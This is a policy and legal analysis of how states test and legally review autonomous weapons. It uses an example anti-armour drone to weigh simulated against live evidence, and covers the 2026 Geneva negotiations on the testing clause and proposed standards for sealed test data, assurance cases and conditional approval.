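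Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the armed services committees, asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. Their letter, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August, uses GAO's figures. DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173, although GAO says several factors contributed. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. GAO also raised concerns that the armed services might be using the middle-tier route to avoid operational and live fire testing requirements. It suggested that Congress consider whether to require DOT&E to oversee these programmes in some form.

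By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Warren and Norcross argue that the public needs the reports to judge whether expensive weapons are safe and effective. They cite a law that requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of any report it classifies or restricts. The text they quote covers reports to Congress, not publication on a website, so their case for publication relies more on what they describe as more than 40 years of congressional intent.

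Pentagon lawyers can presumably still obtain restricted test reports. Outsiders have lost more, because DOT&E used its annual reports to disclose problems such as the 65 deficiencies the F-35 simulator had when officials accredited it. Foreign governments that buy American weapons have to conduct their own legal reviews, and they now have less public evidence for checking the seller's claims.

### Responsible AI and the push for speed

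Before approving an AI-enabled weapon, senior officials must also verify that its use will be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's October finding that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing shortage and give the council a formal charter.

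The Pentagon has been trying to adopt AI faster. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), its January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. The board could therefore presumably waive the rules in the test manuals, including the one that keeps independent test data from developers. It could not waive section 4171, because it is a statute. In June, a presidential memorandum called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also made the assurance of reliable and controllable AI one of its four pillars, but it did not assign the work to an office or direct funds to it.

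Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago, but they criticize the Pentagon for not building up its capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They argue that hurried testing can also slow adoption, because troops may stop trusting systems whose faults nobody has identified. They are writing mainly about generative AI, but the shortage of testers affects other systems too.

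The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may change who buys weapons like the example drone. Hegseth announced it in September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027. Officials plan to talk to Congress by the end of December about the command's powers to buy equipment. If Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

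The memo, as Vincent describes it, does not change Directive 3000.09. The directive applies throughout the Pentagon, so the command's autonomous weapons would still need testing and senior approval. But the directive makes the armed services, the defence agencies and, named separately, Special Operations Command responsible for arranging legal reviews. If the new command starts to buy its own weapons, the Pentagon would have to add it to that list or make clear who reviews them.

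### The example drone on an ordinary route and a fast one

The way the Pentagon buys the drone would affect both the testing and who checks it:

| Requirement | Major programme | Middle-tier programme | Urgent purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senior approval | Yes, unless waived | Yes, unless waived | Yes, unless waived |
| Legal ban on simulation-only testing | Applies | Does not apply | Does not normally apply |
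| Main operational test | Initial operational test in the field | Operational demonstration | Tailored test, with some work possible after deployment |
| DOT&E approval of the test plan | Always | If on the oversight list | If on the oversight list |

If the drone were part of a major programme, its current test record would not be enough for full production. The 100,000 simulated attacks alone could not count as operational testing. The 60 live trials might contribute some data, but if the developer's staff conducted them, the trials could not replace the operational test. By law, contractors may not take part in the operational test unless they would also support the drone in combat. In that test, trained troops would have to use production-standard drones in the field, against realistic threats and under a plan that DOT&E had approved.

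This would be much better evidence, but it still might not establish a low error rate. Suppose the troops made 40 attacks without a wrong engagement. Even if they tested the same version as the developer and the reviewer could add their results to the developer's 60 trials, 100 trials without an error would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3 per cent, 30 times a limit of one in 1,000. Section 4171 requires real testing but does not specify how much, so DOT&E could find the testing adequate for judging combat performance while the lawyer still lacked evidence about rare mistakes.

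The formal testing requirements for the middle-tier route need not be much weaker. If the drone would go straight from this route into regular service, the Department of Defense requires testers to plan the demonstration as if it were an initial operational test. Directive 3000.09 also still requires realistic testing. But DOT&E approves test plans only for programmes on its oversight list, which in February 2026 included about one in seven middle-tier efforts. For the rest, the service that wants the weapon largely judges for itself whether the testing is adequate.

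The reviewer has the least time when a purchase is urgent. The Pentagon uses this route for equipment it can field in less than two years, and the test strategy includes an assessment after deployment, so the drone could reach troops before testers had finished examining it. If the deputy secretary also waived senior approval, the legal review would be one of the few remaining chances for someone outside the programme to question the simulated error rate. Until the field results arrived, the reviewer could limit approval to use in open desert or to attacks in which an operator identifies the target.

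## Practice in other states and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments outside the United States publish little about their weapons reviews, and even less about how reviewers treat simulated tests. The closest thing to a shared international standard is a clause on testing in a text that governments negotiated in Geneva from 2024 to 2026. In the last weeks of the negotiations, part of the argument over that clause was whether it should call for "realistic" simulations.

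### How many states review their weapons

No official register lists the states that carry out legal reviews. Fewer than 20 states had a known formal procedure, according to estimates from the mid-2010s. The Protocol has more than 170 parties, so that is at most about one party in nine. The estimates leave out states that review their weapons without disclosing it. The number may have risen since, because Australia has convened three expert meetings on the subject, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025, where officials described their countries' practices.

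Membership of the Protocol is a poor guide to whether a state reviews its weapons. Ukraine pointed out in September 2026 that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a United Nations transcript of the Geneva talks. The UN makes these transcripts by automatic speech recognition and does not treat them as official records. They regularly render LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) as "laws" or "loss", so any wording quoted from them is approximate.

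### What governments have published about simulated evidence

The United Kingdom described its weapons reviews in a short Ministry of Defence paper in 2016. Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre carry them out at successive stages of a purchase. The paper covers procedure and legal questions but sets no standard for simulated tests. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI, deals more directly with engineering and would cover the example drone's software. Neither document sets an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of live trials, so a British reviewer would have to decide how much weight to give the drone's 60 live trials.

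British diplomats in Geneva were more specific about simulation, suggesting that states should use it "when necessary", since a state may be able to establish a weapon's performance by other means. This makes sense for a weapon that is cheap to fire on a range. It is less helpful for the example drone, because live trials leave so much about its performance unknown that simulation is plainly necessary, and the British wording does not specify how good the simulator has to be.

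Australia's 2024 guide extends legal review across the life of an autonomous weapon. Under that approach, the drone's simulated error rate would be provisional, and the reviewer could revisit it when the software changed or field results came in. Australia also told the Geneva meeting that realistic simulations help give a state confidence in a system and inform the human judgement that lawful use requires.

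The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint paper on weapons reviews to the talks in 2017. Like the British paper, it is mainly about how to organise a review, and it gives reviewers no threshold for simulated error rates. Switzerland has since clarified its position on updates. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 2 September 2026, it refused to support deleting a paragraph on modified weapons because the paragraph on new weapons does not explicitly cover further development of existing ones. Britain wanted the paragraph on modified weapons to apply to changes with a "material" impact, which it called the standard more familiar to people who conduct reviews.

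France, Israel and China appear to have published nothing on how their reviewers weigh simulated tests. In Geneva, however, they took different positions on what an international text should require of a weapon's behaviour. France supported requiring autonomous weapons to be "adequately" predictable, explainable and traceable, arguing that full explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for machine learning. Israel objected that requiring predictable effects might imply more certainty than the law of war demands. China wanted all three terms deleted and asked the meeting to respect each country's national circumstances and military context.

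These positions are on a draft and may not match what the three countries' reviewers do in private. A foreign government that bought the example drone from one of these countries could not learn from public documents what the seller's lawyers had accepted as proof. It would have to ask for the test record and make its own assessment of the simulator.

### The testing clause in the Geneva draft

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its member states asked a Group of Governmental Experts to agree by consensus on "elements of an instrument", meaning building blocks for a possible agreement, and left open whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group.

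The example drone falls within the group's subject because it chooses its own targets within a class, armoured vehicles. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September 2026, the Chair put on record that the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon to cover such weapons, but that it might not cover a weapon sent against a particular formation that attackers had already picked out. The American directive makes almost the same distinction.

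GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the official draft of 18 December 2025, said that states "should" ensure that people understand an autonomous weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects in different circumstances. It listed testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", as one way to do so. It also used "should" for legal reviews, but noted that these measures were in addition to states' legal obligations.

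The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the aim, but in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group on 4 March, it cautioned that realistic simulations can only give indications of how "simpler, deterministic autonomous weapons systems" will behave. It argued that states could not reliably test more complex systems this way, and that many of those systems could not be under meaningful human control anyway.

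The objection is partly right, but it should not depend on whether a system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The example drone's recognition software may well be deterministic, since its numbers are frozen after training. It is still hard to test, because no two real approaches to a tank produce the same pictures, and nobody can simulate all of them. The variety of scenes the weapon will meet and how faithfully the simulator reproduces them limit the evidence. Simulations have also provided useful evidence about complex systems. In the driverless-car tests described earlier, simulated and real results agreed closely enough to save hundreds of drives. The coalition's objection is stronger for rare errors, which matter most for the drone.

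The clause had changed by the summer. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a new version of the text dated 5 June and a draft final report that it circulated on 7 July. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on the July draft, describes the provision as covering testing "in realistic and variable operational environments". The ICRC called the requirements on testing and reliability essential to meaningful human control and urged states to keep them.

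### Who removed "realistic", and why

The Chair left the word out of the suggestions he issued in early August. When the group reached the clause on 2 September, he explained that delegations agreed on the importance of testing but still had questions about its scope and methods. He said the draft needed to avoid "unconstructive ambiguity", including about what counts as a realistic simulation. He did not name any state that had asked for the change, and no delegation that spoke that day said it had done so.

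The Chair also mentioned an older worry that the clause might seem to permit testing in combat. He said the language had changed over time to keep testing within simulations and off the battlefield. Brazil, which shared the concern, would have preferred to keep the reference to realism but could accept the new text. It warned against any further edit implying that states might test autonomous weapons in real operations.

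That worry is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "in operational environments", but a weak reason to drop "realistic", because making a simulation more realistic does not turn it into a battle. The two problems seem to have been confused in the drafting. For example, Russia proposed that the clause refer to "simulations in the operational environment" and said this would make the meaning unambiguous, but the phrase could mean either a computer model of a battlefield or an exercise held on one.

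The ICRC, Ireland, Australia and Mexico all wanted the word "realistic" restored. Mexico argued that tests need to reflect the unpredictability of real combat because of these systems' limitations and the risk of algorithmic bias. Ireland said that purely virtual simulations would not be enough for robust testing. This suggests that Ireland read "realistic simulations" as including physical exercises, which militaries also call simulations. Ukraine's position was less clear, because it called realistic simulations pivotal and said they must reproduce the actual circumstances of use, but then strongly supported the existing clause, which no longer included the word.

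Delegations offered several replacements during the day. The table compares them with the December draft and applies each to the example drone.

| Proposed by | Wording on simulation | What it would mean for the example drone |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments" | The state should be able to defend its simulator as realistic, but can choose in what respect |
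| Russia | "simulations in the operational environment" | The simulated attacks need the right setting, with no stated degree of likeness |
| United States | Simulations "to assess the reliability" of the weapon, including how it identifies, selects and engages targets | The tests must cover target selection, with no stated degree of likeness |
| United Arab Emirates | Simulations "designed to assess their performance under anticipated operational conditions" | The developer must have aimed at the conditions the military expects |
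| ICRC | Simulations "representative of" the expected operational environment, "to the extent feasible" | The scenes must match the expected setting as far as the developer can manage |
| United Kingdom | "including, when necessary, within simulations" | The state can leave simulation out if other evidence is good enough |
| Spain | No mention of simulation | Any kind of testing would do |
| Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security | Testing within "representative and anticipated operational environments", including by simulation | Live trials, too, must represent the expected setting |

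The American proposal would require less than the Pentagon's own directive, which insists on testing under realistic conditions. The American delegation objected to what it called an abstract requirement to understand a weapon, saying the law of war contains no such norm. It wanted to tie the whole paragraph to the rules on attack. Its version has one advantage for a legal reviewer. It names the functions that tests should cover, so a developer could not satisfy it merely by showing that the drone flies well.

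The ICRC's wording attracted the most support. Belgium, Singapore and Panama backed it, India was willing to accept it or the Russian version, and Ireland thought on first reading that it could add clarity. The ICRC had written it to narrow the gap with the Russian proposal, so it might have been a workable compromise.

### What the word would require

The word "realistic" would not legally oblige a state to do anything, because the clause says "should" and the text is not a treaty. It would still give reviewers, parliaments and foreign buyers a published expectation to cite. If a government reported only the example drone's simulated error rate, a critic could ask how it knew that its simulator was realistic, and a serious answer would have to include validation.

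The Chair was right that "realistic" is ambiguous. A developer could apply it to a simulator whose pictures merely look lifelike, and an opponent of the weapon could say that no simulation of a war is realistic. Negotiators could have kept the requirement and removed the ambiguity by defining the term as engineers do in validation, in terms of a stated purpose and tolerance for error.

"Representative" is the more useful word in the drone example because it applies to the whole collection of test scenes, not just each picture. If buses at dusk are much rarer in the simulator than in the field, the overall error rate could be badly wrong even if every simulated bus looks perfect. The ICRC's version would let a critic object to the mix of scenes as well as their appearance. Its weakness is the phrase "to the extent feasible". A state with no recordings of an enemy's newest tank could fairly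 rely on that phrase, but so could a state that had not paid for enough test flights.

The loss of the word "variable" received less attention but may matter as much. A delegate speaking for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security warned that without it the clause would allow tests in a narrow range of environments that do not reflect actual use. For example, a developer could run all 100,000 attacks over the same stretch of desert at noon. The simulation might be realistic in every detail and still provide no evidence of how the weapon would perform in a town in the rain.

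If the clause mentions simulations without any such qualifier, a state can run many simulated attacks, report the total and say it has tested its weapon as the text recommends, without showing that the simulator resembles real conditions. A critic could still argue that the clause is meant to ensure people understand what the weapon will do in different circumstances, and that a poor simulator doesn't provide that understanding. But this argument is longer and easier for a government to dispute.

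Even without the missing word, Article 36 requires a party to Additional Protocol I to review the weapon, and the party can't do that honestly with a simulator it has no reason to trust. Restoring the word would not create a duty to hold live trials, because the December draft included simulations as only one part of testing and evaluation and did not specify the rest.

### The report that the group adopted

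The Chair's revised draft, circulated on 3 September, no longer contained a provision against manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Russia had called the provision superfluous because legal reviews already prevent states from developing such weapons. Norway had replied that the provision and legal reviews belonged together, since the provision would have emphasized what follows when a weapon fails its review. In the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, Chile also complained that explainability no longer had equal standing with predictability, reliability and traceability. India thought the risk-mitigation measures needed more discussion because they had received less attention than other parts of the text.

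The provision on legal reviews fared better. China, Israel, Türkiye and the United States had objected to saying that states "must" carry out reviews, while Norway insisted on the word because it regards reviews as a legal obligation. Türkiye's statement on 4 September indicates that the provision, by then paragraph 37, still contained "must" on the last day. This was firmer than December's "should", but Türkiye recorded its understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The stronger verb may therefore add nothing for countries that, like Türkiye, are not party to Additional Protocol I.

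The group adopted its report by consensus that night. The official date is 4 September because the Chair proposed stopping the clock, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th and calls the report "significantly watered down". A week later, Austria similarly complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

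The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, records the Chair presenting the report to states. He said its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The purpose behind the testing clause therefore survived. Neither his summary nor Türkiye's statement quotes the clause, so neither shows whether the word "realistic" was restored. A lawyer who wants to rely on the clause should take its wording from the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, because delegations were changing the text until the final evening and it may not match the August suggestions.

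### What the November 2026 Review Conference decided

The group recommended that the treaty's members endorse its elements at their Seventh Review Conference and decide there how to continue. Many members wanted to go further and start negotiating a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported this or were open to it. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort.

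The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, the legal news service Jurist reported. Decisions under the CCW require consensus, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The 128 member states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

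Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and Stop Killer Robots considered the decision diluted. The Swiss have a point, because the group must now write an instrument, whereas its previous task was to formulate elements for one. But the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November will also have to agree to whatever the group produces.

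For now, neither the September elements nor the November decision gives states any new testing duty, such as validating a simulator, publishing an error rate or holding a live trial.

The drafting in 2027 and 2028 could change this, depending mostly on whether the testing clause says "must" or "should". If a protocol says states "must" test autonomous weapons in representative conditions, a party that relied on an unvalidated simulator would be in breach. If the clause keeps "should", testing would be only a recommendation, even in a binding protocol. A protocol would also bind only the states that consent to it, and those most opposed to a treaty include some of the largest developers of these weapons. A government that wants to field the drone in 2027 will have to set its own standard for the simulated evidence.

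## Proposed standards of evidence and approval with conditions

Engineers and lawyers have proposed standards that such a government could adopt. They cover where test data should come from, who should hold it, how the developer should present it, and what happens when evidence is missing. None sets a permitted rate of wrong engagements. Under most of them, the example drone's present record could at best justify approval limited to certain conditions. Somebody then has to enforce those conditions and decide what happens when the software changes.

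### Test data close to the expected use

*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* lists 22 recommendations on test, evaluation, verification and validation. American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed it in December 2024 after nearly two years of discussion, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from CNAS, a Washington think tank. The discussions were an unofficial "track 2" dialogue in which nobody spoke for a government, so the practices bind no state. Agreement between American and Chinese experts is still notable because their governments agreed on so little in Geneva.

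The practices call for test data from conditions "as close as possible" to those of deployment, ideally recorded in the real world. Developers may supplement it with synthetic data when they have few chances to record military targets or when an enemy prevents recording. Test plans should state when testers will use simulation, how faithful it must be and how they will validate it. The plans should also make it possible to check whether the system meets legal requirements.

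The example drone's developer did the reverse, using simulation for nearly all of its evidence and live trials as the supplement. It has good reason to simulate an enemy's newest tank, but not tractors and buses, which it could film on farms and in bus stations. The recommendation is therefore strictest for civilian vehicles, where the developer can most easily comply and the reviewer most needs evidence about distinction.

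A developer can abuse the phrase "as close as possible" by treating its own budget as the limit of what is possible. The requirement also works only if the military can predict where it will fight. A drone tested thoroughly on one country's roads may encounter quite different lorries in the next. Testers can partly address this by adding scenes that deliberately differ from those the developer had in mind, such as scenes with vehicles from another continent, and measuring how quickly performance falls. The practices likewise call for tests of unusual cases in harsh and uncertain surroundings.

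### Recorded origins and sealed test sets

The same experts want states to assure the "custody, provenance, and quality" of data for training and testing. Provenance is a record of where each item came from and who has handled it. For a rendered image, it would include the simulator's version, the 3D models and the settings. The Pentagon's AI manual also requires testers to keep their test data from the developer. With both safeguards, a reviewer could check that the drone had not trained on its test images, and that the training and test images were not rendered from the same supplier's 3D model of a tractor.

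For the example drone, a government team would have to record new images, because the developer used all 4,000 real ones in training. This would be much cheaper than staging attacks. Suppose the team filmed 3,000 different civilian vehicles with the drone's camera, and the software chose none of them as a target. If the vehicles were a fair sample of those the drone would meet, the reviewer could be 95 per cent confident that the software would target fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles.

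That limit is far tighter than any the 60 live trials can show, but it doesn't cover the flight, the radio link or the dive, and it is a rate per vehicle rather than per attack. If the drone passed ten civilian vehicles before each attack, the limit would be about one wrong choice in 100 attacks. The team would also need 3,000 separate vehicles in varied places, because filming 30 tractors from 100 angles each would give the reviewer much less evidence.

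A sealed set becomes less useful with repeated testing, because the developer learns a little from each score. Testers can slow this down by reporting only whether the drone passed and by replacing some of the images between attempts.

Contractors may refuse to cooperate. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) lists proprietary claims, fear of liability, classification and reviewers' lack of expertise as obstacles to getting the information a review needs. A state has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, so it should demand the records then. CNAS (2025) recommended that the Pentagon require developers to share more about how they design and engineer military AI systems. If a small country buys only a few dozen drones from abroad, the seller may refuse such a demand. The country can still film its own vehicles and run the drone's finished software on the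 footage, which requires access to the drone but not to the company's training data.

### A minimum number of live trials

The model practices call for testing under real-world conditions but don't specify how much. American law doesn't set an amount either, although it forbids major programmes to rely on simulation alone. A state that wants a minimum has to calculate it from the size of error it wants to detect.

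If the state wants a 95 per cent chance of exposing any drone that attacks the wrong thing once in 20 attacks, it needs 59 independent trials, so the example drone's 60 would be just enough. If the state applied this standard separately to each of the 20 combinations of weather and terrain, the developer would need 1,180 trials. Exposing a drone that attacks the wrong thing once in 1,000 attacks would take about 3,000 trials.

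A minimum of 59 is therefore useful only as protection against a badly wrong simulator. The state's own testers should choose the scenes, because the developer would otherwise meet the minimum with easy ones.

Cost is the obvious difficulty. If each trial without a warhead cost £5,000, 59 trials would cost about £300,000, 1,180 would cost £5.9 million and 3,000 would cost £15 million. The largest of these sums could exceed the price of the first batch of a cheap drone. Engineers can save money by having one drone approach several targets and break off each time, though similar approaches on the same afternoon provide less evidence than the same number of separate trials.

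States could also share the work. Boulanin argued in a 2015 paper for SIPRI that governments have a strong reason to cooperate on reviews because these tests are expensive. They could start by sharing pictures of civilian vehicles, which are rarely secret. However, a common test set is more likely to reach a developer if more governments hold it.

### An assurance case that lawyers can read

An assurance case is a written argument that a system meets a stated requirement, with each claim tied to its evidence. Engineers have long written assurance cases for railways and nuclear plants, and the new UN rules for driverless cars rely on them. A weapons reviewer could ask for an assurance case instead of a collection of test reports.

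For the example drone, the main claim might be: "In open desert by day, the drone makes fewer than one wrong engagement in 1,000 attacks." The developer would then have to set out what that claim depends on:

| Supporting claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The software rarely chooses a wrong target in the simulator | 20 wrong engagements in 100,000 attacks | Separate figures for desert by day |
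| The simulator predicts what happens in the field | 60 live trials without a wrong engagement | Real test images from outside the training set, and a scene-by-scene comparison |
| The test scenes contain a realistic mix of vehicles | None | Traffic counts from similar deserts |
| Troops will use the drone only in open desert by day | None | Orders, or a limit built into the drone |
| The software in service is the version tested | None | A version record and a rule for updates |

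A lawyer with no training in statistics can see from this table that a good result in the first row cannot make up for an empty box in the third. The same information would be easy to miss in several hundred pages of test reports.

The danger is that developers write assurance cases to persuade. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the field of AI safety has borrowed the vocabulary of verification and validation to justify "unverifiable and unsubstantiated claims" about what AI can do. Traditional safety engineering has also failed at times. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its contractor had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case missed the main dangers, partly because its writers assumed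 from the start that the aircraft was safe.

A reviewer can guard against this by having an independent team attack the case, then reading both the case and the team's critique. The developer should also have to list its own reasons for doubt. These measures work only if the critics can see the underlying data, so an assurance case increases the need for sealed tests and recorded origins and cannot replace them.

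### The good practices from the expert meetings

Six lawyers, Damian Copeland, Netta Goussac, Natalia Jevglevskaja, Rain Liivoja, Lauren Sanders and Renato Wolf, have been drafting guidance on how to conduct reviews, which grew out of Australia's expert meetings. Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski describe the early work in Articles of War's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). Researchers read every written submission that states made to the Geneva talks between 2013 and 2023 and found that states' views on legal reviews had developed little. They reduced the submissions to six themes and 18 points, which the 2023 meeting in Sydney expanded into 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice".

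*Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) reports that government and outside experts from eight states attended the next Sydney meeting. They discussed the role of industry, the security of autonomous weapons and how much states should disclose. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland and Liivoja, 2025) reports on the third meeting and covers national practices and the work of the ICRC and academics.

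The final text, *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, was "forthcoming" in August 2025. It had apparently not come out by early October 2026. The University of Queensland's list of Liivoja's publications has entries up to that date but does not include it.

Goussac and Liivoja previewed some of its ideas for the Lieber Institute. They wrote that states should make legal review part of designing and buying a weapon, including through faster purchasing routes, instead of leaving it until the end. States should also plan how to obtain data from industry. If the reviewer concludes that a weapon's normal use would be unlawful, that advice should override any advice in favour of using it.

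These demands concern procedure, and nothing in the preview sets a standard for simulated evidence. Following them could still have changed the example drone's record. A reviewer who joined while the developer was collecting images could have asked it to keep 1,000 of the 4,000 real ones for testing. By the time the developer submitted its results, the only remedy was to record more real images.

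Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a state follows such standards. Buchan observes that confidential reviews lead to uneven rigour and doubts about whether states conduct them at all. Goussac and Liivoja reply that a state can explain how, when and against which standards it reviews weapons without revealing the results. For example, a government could announce that it requires 3,000 sealed images of civilian vehicles but keep the drone's score secret. It would need more care in publishing the tested conditions, since an enemy could work out from them where the drone was likely to fail.

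Openness about procedure would not settle how much evidence is enough. Goussac and Liivoja concede that legal reviews apply existing law and cannot decide which standards states ought to adopt. A government could follow all 30 elements and still approve the drone based on its error rate in simulation.

### Who loses when the evidence is missing

If technical experts cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan treats refusal as the last resort. The reviewer would first consider approving it with conditions, such as purely defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control at all times.

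The example drone's experts would struggle on every count. They cannot fully explain how its software recognises a tank. They can predict its behaviour well only in the simulator, and the test record contains no attempt to deceive or hack it. Purely defensive use would defeat the purpose of a weapon that searches for tanks, and an enemy will try to make the drone's surroundings unstable. Direct human control is therefore the most promising condition.

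If "explainable" means a full account of why a neural network made each choice, no expert could meet the burden for this kind of software. France made a similar point in Geneva. But Buchan's fallback conditions show that he does not want every unexplained system banned. Strong results from sealed tests could reasonably make up for some of the missing explanation, but not for a missing test.

Meeting the burden also takes time, which governments at war may not have. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, by West, Keene and colleagues, starts from the principle that the side that adapts faster gains the advantage. An army that wants the drone for a tank battle could lose that battle while waiting a year for 3,000 trials.

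Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, has warned against cutting tests short to keep ahead of China. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he says that militaries would then discover on the battlefield that their systems don't work as intended, while the enemy was trying to counter them. An unreliable weapon adds little military advantage, even if it arrives early. If a military does need a weapon soon, a reviewer can quickly approve a narrow use, such as attacks in which an operator confirms each target, and widen the approval as test results come in.

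### Restrictions on place, target, time and control

Article 36 leaves room for conditional approval, and *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* gives a technical reason for it. The paper argues that a system is reliable only for a particular task when a particular user operates it, so a test result is more useful for deciding which uses to permit than for judging the weapon as a whole. States accepted a similar idea by consensus in Geneva in 2023. Under the text they agreed on, as given in *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* in Articles of War, reviews should consider a weapon's technical performance, intended use, tasks and types of targets.

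A reviewer can enforce a restriction through orders or through the design of the weapon. Buchan quotes Marco Sassòli's suggestion that approval may require "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". For the example drone, the main options are:

| Restriction | How to build it into the drone | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Open desert only | A map boundary beyond which the drone cannot attack | False satellite signals mislead the drone about its position, or displaced families camp inside the boundary |
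| Tanks only | Software that refuses to attack any other class of vehicle | The software mistakes a tractor for a tank |
| Ten minutes of searching | A timer that disarms the warhead | A bus arrives within the ten minutes |
| An operator confirms each target | A warhead that arms only on the operator's signal | The operator approves without looking properly |

A time limit on the search helps because the commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the search area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 8 per cent in ten minutes and 39 per cent in an hour. A shorter search therefore gives the software fewer opportunities to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target, although it does not improve the software itself.

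Restricting approval to certain conditions adds no evidence and can reduce the amount that is relevant. If only 15 of the 60 live trials took place in open desert by day, a reviewer who limited approval to those conditions would have 15 relevant trials. With no errors in 15 trials, the upper limit on the error rate is about 18 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for all 60. The restriction may still be sensible, because fewer civilians are likely to be present and the task is probably easier, but the reviewer should not describe the drone as proven in those conditions.

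Effective human supervision can greatly reduce the number of wrong attacks. If operators stopped 90 per cent of the drone's wrong choices, whatever their cause, an error rate at the 4.9 per cent limit would fall to about one in 200 attacks. To bring it below one in 1,000, they would have to stop 98 per cent. A military can measure this share cheaply by showing operators recorded images in which the software has chosen wrongly and counting how many they reject. The test has to reproduce the time pressure and picture quality of real attacks. It also has to include long runs of correct choices, because people who have seen the software get 500 targets right may stop checking.

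Written restrictions work only if soldiers know about them. Buchan quotes participants in the 2023 Sydney meeting as saying that users and their legal advisers need to understand the conditions for which a reviewer approved a weapon. This is difficult if the review is classified above the clearance level of the unit that launches the drone. A short card that travels with the weapon could list the permitted terrain, light, targets and software version without disclosing the test results.

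Somebody also has to check whether troops keep to the limits. A loitering munition destroys its own records when it explodes, so it would need to transmit its position, the time and its last images before impact, and jamming could block the transmission. Commanders under pressure may also treat a restriction as advice, particularly if the weapon has worked well outside it. If the military plainly expects to use the weapon in towns, approving it only for desert use would make the review a formality.

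### When an update requires a new review

Suppose the enemy starts putting tyres on its tanks, and engineers retrain the drone with 500 images of tanks disguised this way. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout the model, so the drone's response to buses may change even though nobody added a picture of one. The Pentagon's 2025 testing guidebook (Department of Defense) gives frequent changes of this kind as one reason testers find it hard to generalise from earlier results.

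Buchan would require a new review only after a material change and rejects the view that states must review AI-enabled weapons continuously. Other authorities set similar thresholds. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, distinguishes "significant changes" from "minor changes" that do not alter a weapon's operational effects, as Vestner and Borgesano explain for the Lieber Institute. An officer quoted in an ICRC blog post says that Belgium reviews weapons already in its arsenal if a modification alters their function. Britain's 2016 paper went further, promising a review after "any change" in a system's use or capability, but its diplomats in Geneva preferred the word "material".

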